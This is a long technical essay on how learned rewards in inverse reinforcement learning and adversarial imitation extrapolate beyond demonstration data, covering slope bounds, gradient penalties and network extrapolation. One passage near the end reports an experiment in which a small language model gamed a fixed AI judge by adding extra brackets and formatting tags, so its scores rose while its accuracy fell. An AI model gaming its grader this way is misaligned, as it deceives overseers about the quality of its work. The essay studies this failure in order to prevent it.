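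*Cumulative Regret Analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert Algorithm in Lipschitz Bandits* (Ozaki and Liu, 2026) proves that on an interval of length 1, the algorithm's total shortfall from the best payoff never exceeds 2L, where L is the slope bound, no matter how many tries it makes. The algorithm corrects its errors more slowly in higher dimensions. In the worst case, halving the average shortfall in ten dimensions takes about 1,000 times as many tries, and no other algorithm can do much better.

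A policy trained on a fixed set of demonstrations cannot try x = 3 and update the reward, so the upper envelope there stays at 6. In *Min Max Generalization for Two-stage Deterministic Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, Fonteneau, Ernst and colleagues (2012) also work with fixed data, but they look for the actions whose *worst* return is highest across all environments that match the recorded transitions and rewards and obey the slope bounds. For the first step, the lower-envelope formula gives the worst possible reward.

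Fonteneau and colleagues plan for the worst case because ordinary methods treat a poorly covered area as if it behaved like the well-covered area next to it. A policy may then lead to a place that was predicted to be favorable but is not. Their slope bounds limit squared differences, which ignore the sign just as absolute values do, so the pessimism comes entirely from minimizing the return over the permitted environments. Maximizing it under the same limits would give the upper envelope for the first reward. Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time) even for two steps, so they compute looser lower bounds.

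### Can a small L make the problem negligible?

The width of the band is proportional to L, so an obvious reply is to choose L so small that the direction hardly matters.

The reply is partly right near the data. With L = 2, the reward at x = 1.05 must be between 1.9 and 2.1. Over 100 steps, the width of that range adds up to at most 20, on a return of about 200. More data would enlarge the area where the bound is useful, but Tang and colleagues note that progress may be slow when the inputs have many dimensions. More recordings of the same behavior also do little to tighten the bound in places the expert never visits.

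Further from the data, lowering L cannot rule out the mistake. The rewards at x = 0 and x = 1 differ by 1, so L must be at least 1 to fit them. At L = 1, the band at x = 3 still runs from 0 to 4. Beyond x = 1, the straight line is the upper envelope and the true reward is the lower one, so the bound allows both.

Suppose the designer gives up on fitting the data exactly and sets L = 0.1. The closest fit (in squared error) is then 1.45 at x = 0 and 1.55 at x = 1, and a line through these points reaches 1.75 at x = 3. The policy still prefers x = 3, where it gets 0 instead of the 2 available at x = 1. The learned reward at x = 3 is smaller, but so is the difference between the two demonstrations that the reward was supposed to express. Setting L = 0 makes the reward constant, so every policy is optimal under it.

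A small L can change the behavior of policies that get a bonus for random actions, as in the *maximum-entropy* inverse reinforcement learning that Yue and colleagues build on. In a one-step choice with a bonus weight of 1, the probability of each option is proportional to e raised to its score. Given a choice between x = 1 and x = 3, such a policy picks x = 3 about 88 percent of the time under the original straight line and 55 percent of the time with L = 0.1, so it improves but still picks the wrong input more often. It also chooses between the demonstrations with nearly equal probabilities. Given x = 0 and x = 1, it picks the better one 52 percent of the time instead of 73.

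Setting L too low can also make even the lower edge of the band an overestimate. With L = 0.1 and the compromise values above, the band at x = 3 runs from 1.35 to 1.75, but the true reward there is 0. The lower envelope is a lower bound only if the true reward obeys the assumed slope bound and the values at the data points are right. Setting L too high is safer but widens the band.

### When the demonstrations carry no rewards

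If no rewards are recorded, the designer can fix one value by convention, such as a reward of 2 at x = 1. A slope bound of L = 2 then allows any reward from 0 to 4 at x = 0.

At x = 3 this makes no difference, because only the data point at x = 1 mattered there. At x = −1 the band widens from [−1, 3] to [−2, 6]. For a given slope bound, the width of the band now depends only on the distance to the one input with a fixed value, however many demonstrations are closer. If the expert visited every whole number from 0 to 10 but only the reward at 0 is fixed, the band at x = 11 is 44 wide. It would be at most 4 wide if every demonstration had a recorded reward.

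Demonstrations could still give an algorithm reason to reject the straight line. If the expert could have gone on to x = 3, and x = 3 were really worth 4, a good expert would have gone there. This inference relies on assuming that the expert acts well and on knowing which inputs the expert could reach, not on the slope bound.

Such a comparison is also hard to make with fixed data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) looks for rewards that explain the demonstrations by imposing a condition that should hold for every state and action. In its offline version for large problems, it checks this condition only where there are data, which leaves out an input like x = 3. It also restricts rewards to between 0 and 1, so a mistaken score can't exceed 1, but an unfamiliar input can still get that maximum. *BiCQL-ML* (2025), another offline method, adds a separate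 penalty for overestimated long-run values outside the data.

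## Which of the permitted rewards training selects

A good objection to the envelope argument is that training returns only one of the many rewards a slope bound permits, and it does not select that one at random. If common training methods tended to select rewards that are low away from the data, training would make the learned reward pessimistic there even though the bound does not.

In the running example (rewards of 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, with L = 2), the reward at x = 3 can be anything from −2 to 6, and the true reward there is 0. The rules below produce values at both ends of that range, and the low values come from something other than the bound.

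### Midpoints and closed formulas

Hong and colleagues use the midpoint of the two envelopes, which gives a reward of 2 at x = 3. No other weighting of the envelopes has a smaller worst-case error. At x = 3, the midpoint can be off by up to 4 and the lower envelope by up to 8. A designer who cares only about accuracy therefore has a reason to avoid the lower envelope.

The midpoint never exceeds the best demonstrated reward. Suppose the data point that sets the lower envelope at x has reward y and is at distance D from x. The lower envelope is then y − LD and the upper one is at most y + LD, so their average is at most y. The same argument, applied to the data point that sets the upper envelope, shows that the midpoint never drops below the worst demonstrated reward. This lower bound rules out ranking pessimism, which requires unfamiliar inputs to score below every demonstration.

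Other published formulas give the top of the band. *A Computationally-Efficient Closed-Form $C^{s,1}$-Extension Formula* (2026) presents a formula for reconstructing a function from exact measurements. In the plain Lipschitz case, this formula is the upper envelope, which equals 6 at x = 3.

*Structure-Preserving Reconstruction of Convex Lipschitz Functionals on Hilbert Spaces from Finite Samples* (Kratsios, 2026) gives a formula for convex functions, whose slope never decreases from left to right. A convex function through the two demonstrations must keep climbing at least as steeply beyond x = 1, so it is at least 4 at x = 3. With slopes up to 2 allowed, the formula gives 6, the top of the band that the slope bound permits. Kratsios proves that the formula is accurate only in a region that the samples cover densely, which does not include x = 3. If we instead assume that the reward curves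 downward, we can negate the data, apply the formula and negate the result, which gives −2, the bottom of the same band.

### Caps and tightest fits

A simple way to limit overshoot is to clip the reward at the highest demonstrated value. Clipping never increases the difference between two scores, so the slope bound still holds. It lowers the straight line's value at x = 3 from 4 to 2, and a lower cap would not fit the data.

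In the ten-step run described earlier, clipping cuts the learned return of walking right to x = 10 from 66 to 21, which halves the overestimate. But stopping at x = 1 also has a learned return of 21, so the clipped reward does not favor stopping, which is the better plan.

Ties in the learned reward are a problem when most of the available actions are unfamiliar. If the best demonstrated action and 99 unfamiliar ones have the same score, a policy that gets a bonus for acting randomly will pick the demonstrated one 1 percent of the time.

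One could try to break the tie by keeping rewards for unfamiliar inputs strictly below the cap. *On real-valued functions of Lipschitz type* (2024) shows that this is possible under a weaker kind of slope limit, which can vary from input to input. If the rewards on the data lie between a and b, they can be extended to lie strictly between a and b everywhere else. But a reward of 1.999 at x = 3 would satisfy this, and other errors could easily erase such a small margin. The extended rewards also stay above a, so no unfamiliar input scores below the worst demonstration.

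Another idea is to pick the flattest reward that fits the data. *Tug-of-war and the infinity Laplacian* (Peres, Schramm and colleagues) calls a function a *minimal extension* if it fits the data with the smallest possible slope bound. In the example, the smallest bound is 1, and both the straight line and the true reward satisfy it.

An *absolutely minimal* extension meets a stricter condition, which is that in every open region without data, it is no steeper than its values on the region's boundary require. The region to the right of x = 1 has only one boundary point, and a single value requires no slope, so the reward stays at 2 for all x > 1. Peres and colleagues prove that bounded data have exactly one such extension in any space where the distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them, or the limit that path lengths approach if no path is shortest. The extension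 is therefore unique, but it again gives x = 3 the same reward as the best demonstration.

Kyng, Sachdeva and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithms for Lipschitz Learning on Graphs*, compute the same kind of extension on networks of linked points. When all links have the same length, each unlabeled point gets the average of the highest and lowest values among its neighbors, with no extra weight on the lower one. No unlabeled point can therefore exceed the highest label.

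Peres and colleagues obtain this average from a game. Two players repeatedly toss a fair coin, and the winner of each toss moves a token a short distance. When the token reaches a data point, the game ends and the first player receives that point's reward from the second. As the moves get shorter, the value of the game at each starting point approaches the value of the absolutely minimal extension there.

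The game can also include a payment on every turn. Suppose x is limited to the range 0 to 3 and the first player pays a fee each turn (a running payoff of −0.5 in the paper's scaling). The value at x = 3 then drops from 2 to 0. If the first player receives the same amount instead, the value rises to 4. Both value functions satisfy the slope bound of 2, so the sign of the payment determines whether the value rises or falls.

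### Returning to a prior mean

A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions. Before it sees any data, its expected value at each input is a prior mean, often a constant m. After it sees the two demonstrations, its prediction is

r̂(x) = m + w₀·(1 − m) + w₁·(2 − m),

where the weights w₀ and w₁ depend on how similar x is to each demonstrated input. If similarity fades to zero with distance, so do the weights, and the prediction returns to m.

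With a common similarity measure, e raised to minus half the squared distance, the weights at x = 3 are about −0.11 and 0.20. The prediction there depends mostly on m:

| Prior mean m | Prediction at x = 3 | Prediction at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.61 | −1.00 |
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 3.93 | 4.00 |
| *True reward* | *0* | *−2* |

All three predictions fit the data and obey the slope bound of 2. With a prior mean of 0, the predicted reward at x = 3 is slightly above the true reward, even though it is below the rewards of both demonstrations. With a prior mean of −1, the prediction is low enough at x = 3 but not at x = 5. No fixed baseline can stay below a reward that keeps falling, whereas the lower envelope falls as fast as the bound allows.

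Demonstrations also do not determine the reward's zero point. Subtracting 4 from both demonstrated rewards leaves the difference between them unchanged. The demonstrations then score −3 and −2, but with a prior mean of 0, the unfamiliar input x = 3 scores −0.07, the highest of the three.

### Networks that continue in a straight line

Neural networks have no explicit prior mean, but experiments show how some of them behave away from the training data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained networks on simple functions such as quadratics and cosines, then tested them outside the training range. The networks used ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Just outside the data, the predictions became almost perfectly linear along rays from the origin, and a straight line always explained more than 99 percent of their variation.

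They also proved this for very wide two-layer networks trained with squared error. Far enough along a ray, moving a further distance h changes the output by approximately β·h, where the slope β depends on the training data and the direction of the ray. The theorem does not require β to be negative.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) reports experiments in which standard networks typically continued the local trend past the edge of the data. In the running example, that trend is upward, and continuing it gives a reward of 4 at x = 3.

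Extending the trend can also give the right reward. If the demonstrations included x = 1.5, with a reward of 1.5, the line through the last two points would slope downward and give the correct value of 0 at x = 3. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) makes this condition precise for functions built from straight pieces by requiring every corner to lie inside the training range. A ReLU network trained on |x| over a range that includes the corner at 0 extrapolates almost without error.

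Expert data may often fail this condition. An expert climbs to x = 1 and stops, so the recordings show the climb but not the drop beyond it.

The problem remains with newer types of unit. Rocha and colleagues trained networks of GELU units, which are standard in many language models, on x² between −3 and 3. Although a GELU unit flattens out on one side, 14 of the 15 networks grew without limit in both directions. One of these networks gave about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000.

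### Networks that level off

Ziomek and colleagues prove that a single layer-normalization layer keeps the expected output of a very wide network bounded whatever dataset it is trained on, while without layer normalization the output can grow without limit for some datasets. In their tests on proteins larger than any in the training data, networks with layer normalization explained about 50 percent of the variation in the target, compared with 31 percent for the standard network.

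This makes layer normalization useful against extreme errors, but the theorem bounds only the absolute value of the output, so the plateau can still be too high. The bound also depends on how training proceeds. Ziomek and colleagues show that some normalized networks have other parameters that fit the data equally well but give arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere. They add that a bounded extrapolation need not be correct.

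Rocha and colleagues found a plateau well above the data when they trained a network of sigmoid units, whose individual outputs are bounded, on x² over the same range from −3 to 3. The highest value in that range is 9, but outside it the network leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A policy that maximized this output would leave the data even though the output was bounded. This fits the earlier finding that the highest-scoring actions under learned value functions stayed at the edge of the permitted range even with layer normalization.

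In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs shift further from the training data, the predictions of networks with high-dimensional inputs generally move closer to one constant, the best prediction to make without seeing the input. They trained image and text models on eight datasets with three loss functions and tested them on shifted data, such as blurred photographs or sketches of familiar objects. They measured the shift by how easily a simple classifier could be trained to tell the new inputs from the old ones.

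A proposed explanation is that unfamiliar inputs match the network's learned weights less well, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the network's bias terms, which are the same for every input.

With squared error, the constant is the average training label. That would be 1.5 in the running example, although Kang and colleagues did not study one-dimensional inputs. A score of 1.5 at x = 3 is lower than the best demonstration's score, but higher than both the worst demonstration's score and the true reward at x = 3.

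Kang and colleagues show that this drift can produce caution. Their agent could either name the object in a picture, earning 1 if right and −4 if wrong, or abstain and earn 0. With ten equally common classes, naming any given class earned −3.5 on average. As the pictures got noisier, the predicted rewards drifted toward these averages, and the agent abstained more often. A standard classifier trained to name the correct class almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label.

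The caution therefore depends on which actions are in the data. Suppose the records came from an expert who named the object correctly 95 percent of the time for every class. The average recorded reward for naming a class would be 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75. A learned reward that drifted toward that average would make the agent guess when it should abstain. Demonstrations are usually closer to this case, since they mostly record good actions.

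The drift has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered images to fool a classifier, its predictions moved away from the constant and the internal signals grew. Policy training is a lot like this because it searches for inputs with high scores, so it may find inputs of this kind even if most unfamiliar inputs get an average score. In another exception, a model that predicts age from photographs gave higher ages as the researchers added speckled noise, perhaps because the noise looked like wrinkles.

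Later work helps explain why some networks follow a line and others approach a constant. Rocha and colleagues attribute straight-line growth to the combination of no normalization and an unlimited output. Normalization, probability outputs and high-dimensional inputs favor a constant. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) derives a similar result for tabular foundation models, which predict from a table of examples supplied with each query. If distant queries make the model weight all the examples about equally, they all get the same prediction. Rocha and colleagues consider the constant more dangerous in one respect, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than one that is obviously too large.

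### The same rules with negated rewards

To test whether a rule favors low scores or its baseline just happened to be low, we can change the demonstrated rewards from 1 and 2 to −1 and −2 and apply each rule again.

| Rule | Value at x = 3, data 1 and 2 | Value at x = 3, data −1 and −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower envelope | −2 | −6 |
| Gaussian process, prior mean 0 | 0.29 | −0.29 |
| Return to the average label | 1.5 | −1.5 |
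| Midpoint | 2 | −2 |
| Absolutely minimal extension | 2 | −2 |
| Straight line, clipped at the best label | 2 | −4 |
| Straight line | 4 | −4 |
| Upper envelope | 6 | 2 |

The Gaussian process gives x = 3 a lower reward than both demonstrations in the first column and a higher reward than both in the second. It looked pessimistic in the first column because the rewards there were positive and its baseline was zero.

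Negating the rewards in the data negates the learned reward r̂ under five of the rules: the Gaussian process, the average, the midpoint, the absolutely minimal extension and the unclipped line. No rule with this symmetry can guarantee pointwise pessimism, meaning r̂ ≤ r for every permitted true reward r. The reward −r satisfies the same slope bound, so the guarantee would also have to hold when −r is the true reward and the rule learns −r̂. That would require −r̂ ≤ −r, or r̂ ≥ r. The learned reward would then have to equal the true one everywhere, which no rule can guarantee because the data do not determine the true reward everywhere.

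Clipping lacks this symmetry because it caps only high scores, but the cap cannot go below the best demonstration's score. The lower envelope also lacks this symmetry, and it is the only rule in the table that guarantees a lower bound.

The symmetry extends to ordinary network training with squared error. Negating the last layer's weights and bias negates the network's output, and with the usual random starting values the negated network is just as likely as the original. If the negated network trains on negated rewards, its outputs stay opposite to the original's at every step. Averaged over random starts, then, the method by itself is not biased toward low scores. Adding a gradient penalty preserves the symmetry, because a gradient and its negative have the same length, but training that pushes scores down on inputs outside the demonstrations can break it.

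## What gradient penalties enforce and why they help imitation

Blondé and colleagues found that their imitation method learned almost nothing without a gradient penalty and came close to the expert's performance with one, even though the penalty does not favor low scores over high ones. Knowing which function the penalty constrains, and at which inputs, helps explain this result.

### The penalty step by step

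The penalty acts on the discriminator D, the classifier whose output becomes the reward in adversarial imitation. Training minimizes the classifier's usual loss plus

λ · E[(‖∇D‖ − k)²].

Each training step computes this term as follows:

1. Pick a batch of inputs, each a state together with an action.
2. At each input, compute the gradient ∇D and its length ‖∇D‖.
3. Subtract the target k, square the result, and average over the batch (the E in the formula).
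4. Multiply by the weight λ and add the result to the loss.

Gulrajani and colleagues used k = 1 and λ = 10. With these values, an input where the gradient has length 3 contributes 10 × (3 − 1)² = 40 to the average, and an input where it has length 1 contributes nothing. An input where it has length 0 contributes 10, so this version also penalizes D where it is too flat.

The one-sided version replaces ‖∇D‖ − k with max(0, ‖∇D‖ − k), so it does not penalize gradient lengths below k. This is closer to a slope bound, which sets only an upper limit. Gulrajani and colleagues chose the two-sided version because it did slightly better in early tests. Blondé and colleagues found little difference between the two in imitation and concluded that an upper limit is enough.

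Neither version of the penalty depends on whether the reward rises or falls. Suppose we apply the two-sided penalty directly to the reward in the running example, with k = 1. The straight line has a slope of 1 everywhere, and the true reward has a slope of 1 up to x = 1 and −1 beyond it, so neither incurs a penalty. A reward that levels off at 2 beyond x = 1 would incur a penalty of 10 at every sampled point there.

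### Where training applies it

Gulrajani and colleagues call it intractable to enforce the constraint everywhere, so they use a soft penalty at random points. The penalty discourages steep gradients at those points but doesn't rule them out, and it doesn't apply at points that training never samples. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) objects that this leaves significant parts of the input space unexamined.

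Blondé and colleagues compare three ways to choose the points:

- *WGAN-GP*, the method of Gulrajani and colleagues, draws a line segment between a real sample and a generated one and picks a random point on it. In imitation, the segment joins an expert sample to one of the agent's own (the agent being the program that learns to imitate).
- *DRAGAN* adds random noise to expert samples.
- *NAGARD*, which Blondé and colleagues introduce as DRAGAN in reverse, adds the noise to the agent's samples.

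Kodali, Abernethy and colleagues introduced DRAGAN in *On Convergence and Stability of GANs* (2017). They noticed that when an image generator collapsed into producing the same output repeatedly, the discriminator often had very steep gradients around some real images. Penalizing the gradients there made training more stable. But if they pushed the gradients too strongly toward zero, a real image and a noisy copy could get the same score, so they used a target k instead of zero.

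These choices determine where the penalty applies. If the expert's sample is at x = 1 and the agent's is at x = 0, WGAN-GP samples only between 0 and 1, so a slope of 50 at x = 3 would not be penalized. DRAGAN could sample x = 3, because Blondé and colleagues use noise with a variance of 10, which typically moves each coordinate by about 3. But the total distance grows with the number of coordinates. With the 393 state and action coordinates of their simulated humanoid, a noisy sample typically lands about 63 units from the expert's, so the penalty rarely applies close to the demonstration.

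The choice of points also affects whether training converges. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) shows that neither WGAN-GP nor DRAGAN converges on a simple example with a fixed number of discriminator updates per generator update. Simplified penalties on real data alone, or on generated data alone, converge if training starts near the solution. Blondé and colleagues tried a target of k = 0, partly because of such convergence results, but imitation was poor unless λ was very small. A target of 0 pushes D toward a constant, which would give the agent nothing to learn from.

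### Bounding the whole network

Spectral normalization limits how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. If that limit is 1 and no activation function has a slope above 1, the network's slope cannot exceed 1 anywhere, including at inputs never sampled during training.

An older method, weight clipping, also bounds the whole network by forcing every weight into a small range. Gulrajani and colleagues proposed the gradient penalty because clipped networks tended to learn overly simple functions, and their gradients exploded or vanished unless the range was carefully tuned.

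The envelope argument relies on a smoothness bound that holds everywhere. Spectral normalization can provide one, but a gradient penalty usually does not, so a reward trained with a penalty may fall outside the band between the envelopes.

### A bounded discriminator can give an unbounded reward

Blondé and colleagues penalize the gradient of D, but the agent maximizes −log(1 − D). The chain rule gives the slope of this reward:

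‖∇r‖ = ‖∇D‖ / (1 − D) ≤ k / (1 − D).

The limit is 2k at D = 0.5, 10k at D = 0.9 and 100k at D = 0.99, and it grows without bound as D approaches 1. For the other common reward, log D, the limit is k/D, which grows without bound as D approaches 0.

This can make a large difference over a short distance. Suppose k = 1 and D rises at the maximum permitted rate, from 0.5 at a demonstrated input to 0.99 at an unfamiliar input 0.49 away. The reward rises from 0.69 to 4.61, on average about eight times as fast as D, even though D stays within its bound throughout.

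Blondé and colleagues argue that this rarely matters for −log(1 − D) in practice. D is near 0 on the agent's samples early in training, so the limit there is close to k, and if imitation succeeds, D ends up near 0.5. They suggest that log D performs poorly because it is steep where D is near 0, as it is on those early samples. Their argument covers inputs that the agent visits while the discriminator is still learning, and gives no reason to expect a moderate D at an input that neither the agent nor the expert has reached.

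We can avoid the problem by constraining the discriminator's raw output h, before the sigmoid maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Since D = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ), the reward −log(1 − D) equals log(1 + eʰ), and its slope with respect to h is D, which is below 1. Any bound on the slope of h therefore also holds for the reward, and the same is true if the reward is log D. Spectral normalization of the layers that compute h gives such a bound.

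### With and without the penalty

Blondé and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine. The tasks ranged in difficulty from balancing a double pendulum to controlling a humanoid with 376 state coordinates and 17 action coordinates. Each agent had 10 expert demonstrations of about 1,000 steps each. The researchers kept only every 20th step, which left about 500 state-action pairs in total. They ran each setup with five base random seeds and 16 parallel workers, for a fixed 12 or 48 hours.

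The paper's main method is *off-policy*, meaning it stores the agent's experience in a replay buffer and keeps learning from old entries. Without a gradient penalty, the agents collected almost no reward. Spectral normalization helped slightly, and combining it with randomized labels for the expert samples helped considerably more, but the result was still far below the expert. With the penalty, agents came close to the expert's return, and the improvement was large in every task except the pendulum.

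The penalty mattered much less in an *on-policy* version, which learns only from the current policy's experience. Agents reached top performance without the penalty, and did so sooner than with it on two of the five robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. The penalty sped up learning on Hopper and Walker2d and gave the best result on the humanoid.

Blondé and colleagues also measured how well the discriminator satisfied its constraint at the actions the agent chose. Their score is e raised to −max(0, ‖∇D‖ − k)². It equals 1 if the gradient norm is at most k, about 0.37 if the norm exceeds k by 1, and about 0.02 if it exceeds k by 2.

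| Penalty | Points sampled | Constraint score | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Near 0 | Poor |
| WGAN-GP | Between expert and agent samples | Near 1 | Usually the best and most stable |
| DRAGAN | Around expert samples | 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the task | Much better than no penalty, but less stable |
| NAGARD | Around agent samples | 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the task | Similar to DRAGAN |

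Blondé and colleagues varied λ from 0.001 to 10 with WGAN-GP. The score rose with λ in every task and reached 1 at λ = 10. Higher scores coincided with higher returns, which they take as support for their claim that the reward must be smooth.

However, the score describes only a narrow set of inputs. WGAN-GP samples points between the agent and the expert, and a successful agent moves through that region. Even when the score is near 1 there, slopes elsewhere can still be much steeper.

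Spectral normalization limits the slope at every input, but it did little by itself in these runs. It should have done better if a slope limit alone were enough. Its limit may have been a poor fit for these networks, or the gradient penalty may help in some way beyond limiting the slope.

### A larger study with more tuning

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, tested more than 50 design choices by training over 500,000 agents. They used 10 tasks, including opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand. Each task had 11 demonstrations, and they kept every 20th step of each demonstration, as Blondé and colleagues did.

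Spectral normalization performed best overall. Gradient penalties did only slightly worse, about as well as dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training) and weight decay (which keeps the weights small). On the four easiest tasks (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant), these techniques brought little or no improvement, and agents did very well without them. Blondé and colleagues, however, had found gradient penalties essential on the same four tasks.

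Tuning probably explains much of the disagreement. Blondé and colleagues used essentially one configuration, whereas Orsini and colleagues varied dozens of settings together. Discriminators without a penalty did best with a learning rate of one millionth, 100 to 300 times lower than the agent's best rate. Orsini and colleagues suspect that learning this slowly can itself prevent overfitting.

In a later version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout and weight decay also limit slopes, though less directly. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to test, since many techniques that prevent overfitting also make a network less steep. It also doesn't directly account for the agents that succeeded without any such technique.

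The best settings also depended on whether the demonstrations came from humans or trained programs. Discriminators needed more regularization with human demonstrations, which suggests that human quirks are easier to memorize. A gradient target of 1 was slightly better on most tasks, but 0 was much better for hammering with human demonstrations. The evidence therefore supports some protection against overfitting on the harder tasks, but not a particular slope constraint.

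### How a smoother reward steadies value learning

Blondé and colleagues attribute the problem to a discriminator that memorizes the expert's samples. The reward then has narrow spikes at those samples and varies little elsewhere. Off-policy methods estimate long-run value by *bootstrapping*, or training each estimate partly on their own estimate for the next state. A spike in the reward can therefore become a spike in the value estimate, and training then pushes the policy toward it. On-policy training that adds up the rewards of whole runs tends to average such spikes out.

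The reward also changes throughout training because the discriminator learns alongside the agent. The value estimate therefore has to track a reward that is both changing and sharply peaked.

Smoothing the value estimate alone was not enough. All of these off-policy runs used *target policy smoothing*, which adds noise to the action in the bootstrapped estimate so that similar actions get similar values, but the agents still failed without the gradient penalty on the discriminator.

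A bounded reward slope can also bound the slope of the long-run value. Suppose the reward's slope is at most δ, one step of the environment enlarges a small change in state and action by at most a factor A, and the policy turns a small change in state into a change in action at most B times as large. For an environment and policy without randomness, Blondé and colleagues give the value a slope of at most

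δ / √(1 − γ²C), with C = A² · max(1, B²),

if γ²C is below 1. Their proof contains an error. It assumes that the squared length of a sum is at most the sum of the squared lengths, but (1 + 1)² is 4, not 2.

A simple case shows the consequence. Suppose the state never changes, the reward equals the state, the action is constant and has no effect, and γ = 0.99. Then δ = 1, A = 1 and B = 0, and the formula allows a slope of about 7. The value is the state times 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100 times the state, so its actual slope is 100. Adding the lengths themselves gives a valid bound,

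δ / (1 − γA√(1 + B²)),

provided that γA√(1 + B²) is below 1. In this example it gives exactly 100.

The corrected result still supports the idea that a smooth reward helps keep the value smooth, but under a stricter condition. With γ = 0.99 and B = 1, A has to be below about 0.71, so the environment must shrink small differences at every step. These differences tend to grow when a robot is about to fall over.

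### Does the success show that smoothness protects?

These experiments may seem to be evidence against the envelope argument, because the agents visited many states that the expert never did, and a smoother reward led them to good behavior.

But the agents in both studies kept gathering experience, which lets training correct a mistakenly high reward in a way that training on fixed demonstrations can't. If the agent goes to x = 3, that input enters the replay buffer as one of the agent's samples, and the next discriminator updates push its score down. WGAN-GP also begins applying its penalty along segments between x = 3 and the demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues found it best to draw the agent's samples from as large a replay buffer as possible.

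These new samples are also why a smooth reward could guide the agent so well. Blondé and colleagues suggest that WGAN-GP creates paths along which the reward gradually rises from the agent's samples to the expert's. The penalty makes the rise gradual, but the reward rises toward the expert because the classifier learns to score the expert's samples high and the agent's low.

Most of the on-policy agents did fine without the penalty. If the penalty worked mainly by keeping rewards low on unfamiliar states, removing it should have badly hurt these agents too, since they maximize the same kind of reward. The results fit the explanation based on value learning but don't settle the matter, because on-policy training also supplies fresher samples of the agent's current behavior and may correct mistaken rewards sooner.

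Blondé and colleagues did test one method with a fixed reward, *random expert distillation*, which trains the reward in advance to give high scores to inputs that resemble the demonstrations. Its agents got stuck in mediocre behavior in every environment, mostly staying upright until time ran out. These tests did not use a gradient penalty, so we can't tell from them whether one would have helped.

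A direct test would train two discriminators, one with the penalty and one without, freeze both, and train a policy on each using only recorded data. Both studies updated the discriminator throughout their main experiments, so we cannot infer from their success how a smooth but frozen reward would behave.

### Flatness in the policy's parameters

The 2026 results of Ackermann and colleagues are harder to explain by new samples, because their reward models and automated judges stay fixed while the policy trains. In one experiment, a small language model was trained to solve grade-school math problems while another language model graded its answers. It started with 37.5 percent of the test problems correct, and without a safeguard its accuracy fell to 1.9 percent. Accuracy reached 55.5 percent with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model and 67.8 percent with gradient regularization.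 In a similar run with a smaller model, accuracy dropped while the judge's scores rose sharply, as the model learned to get higher scores by adding extra brackets and formatting tags.

This is good evidence that some kind of flatness can protect against errors in a fixed reward. But the method flattens a different function, in different variables. It maximizes

J(φ) − c · ‖∇J(φ)‖²,

where φ stands for the policy's parameters, J(φ) is the policy's expected learned reward, and c is a weight.

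A small gradient in φ does not imply a small slope in the reward's inputs. Suppose a policy with one parameter chooses the action a = 0.01φ, and the reward has a slope of 100 in a. Then J has a slope of 1 in φ. Rewriting the policy as a = φ raises that slope to 100, although neither the reward nor the available actions have changed.

Ackermann and colleagues connect the two kinds of flatness under extra assumptions. The policy must add normally distributed noise of a fixed size to a continuous action, and the reward's gradient must already change at a limited rate. If J is also flat around the final parameters, the reward has a limited slope at the policy's average action. The result covers only the region where the policy ended up. It also doesn't carry over directly to language models, whose outputs are discrete and have no obvious measure of distance.

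The next step of the argument assumes that the *true* reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the learned reward changes faster than that between two nearby actions, it must be wrong about at least one of them. But a learned reward can stay within this bound and still be wrong. The straight line in the running example is never too steep, yet it is 4 too high at x = 3.

In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, the policy's gradient grew as it began to exploit the judge, so avoiding steep regions helped. This would not help if the reward had a broad, mistaken plateau. If the reward leveled off at 6 from x = 3 onward, a policy well inside that region would have almost no gradient and incur almost no penalty. The researchers did not see this happen, but they warn that with such a reward their method could even cause reward hacking, and that monitoring the gradient during training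 could then be misleading.

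## How negative samples supply the downward direction

A reward and its negative satisfy the same slope bound, so the bound alone doesn't determine whether the reward rises or falls with distance from the data. *Negative samples* are inputs on which training pushes the reward down, and their positions determine where it has to fall. In the imitation experiments above, these samples came from the agent's own behavior.

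### A critic with negatives on one side

The simplest way to use negatives is the *Wasserstein critic*, the scoring function in the image generators for which Gulrajani and colleagues designed their gradient penalty. As a reward, it is the function r that maximizes

(mean of r over expert samples) − (mean of r over negative samples)

among all functions with a slope of at most 1. Replacing r with −r reverses the sign of this objective, so the best reward becomes the worst. Adding a constant to r changes nothing, so we can set one expert score to 0.

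The slope bound is still necessary, because without it the difference between the two means could grow without limit. With it, the largest possible difference equals the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the smallest average distance the negative samples would have to move to match the expert samples.

Suppose every expert sample is at x = 0 and every negative is at x = −2. The two scores can differ by at most 2, so an optimal critic has r(0) = 0 and r(−2) = −2. It must rise at the maximum rate between these points, so r(−1) = −1.

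The objective has no term for x = 2. The slope bound allows any value there from −2 to 2, where the expert's score is 0. Both −|x| and x are optimal critics. A policy that maximizes −|x| stays with the expert, while one that maximizes x moves right as far as it can. A ReLU network that extends its local trend would produce x.

The negatives at −2 also give only limited protection on their own side. To the left of −2, the reward can climb again at a rate of 1, so it can return to the expert's score by x = −4 and exceed it farther left.

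### When the distance to the data is an optimal critic

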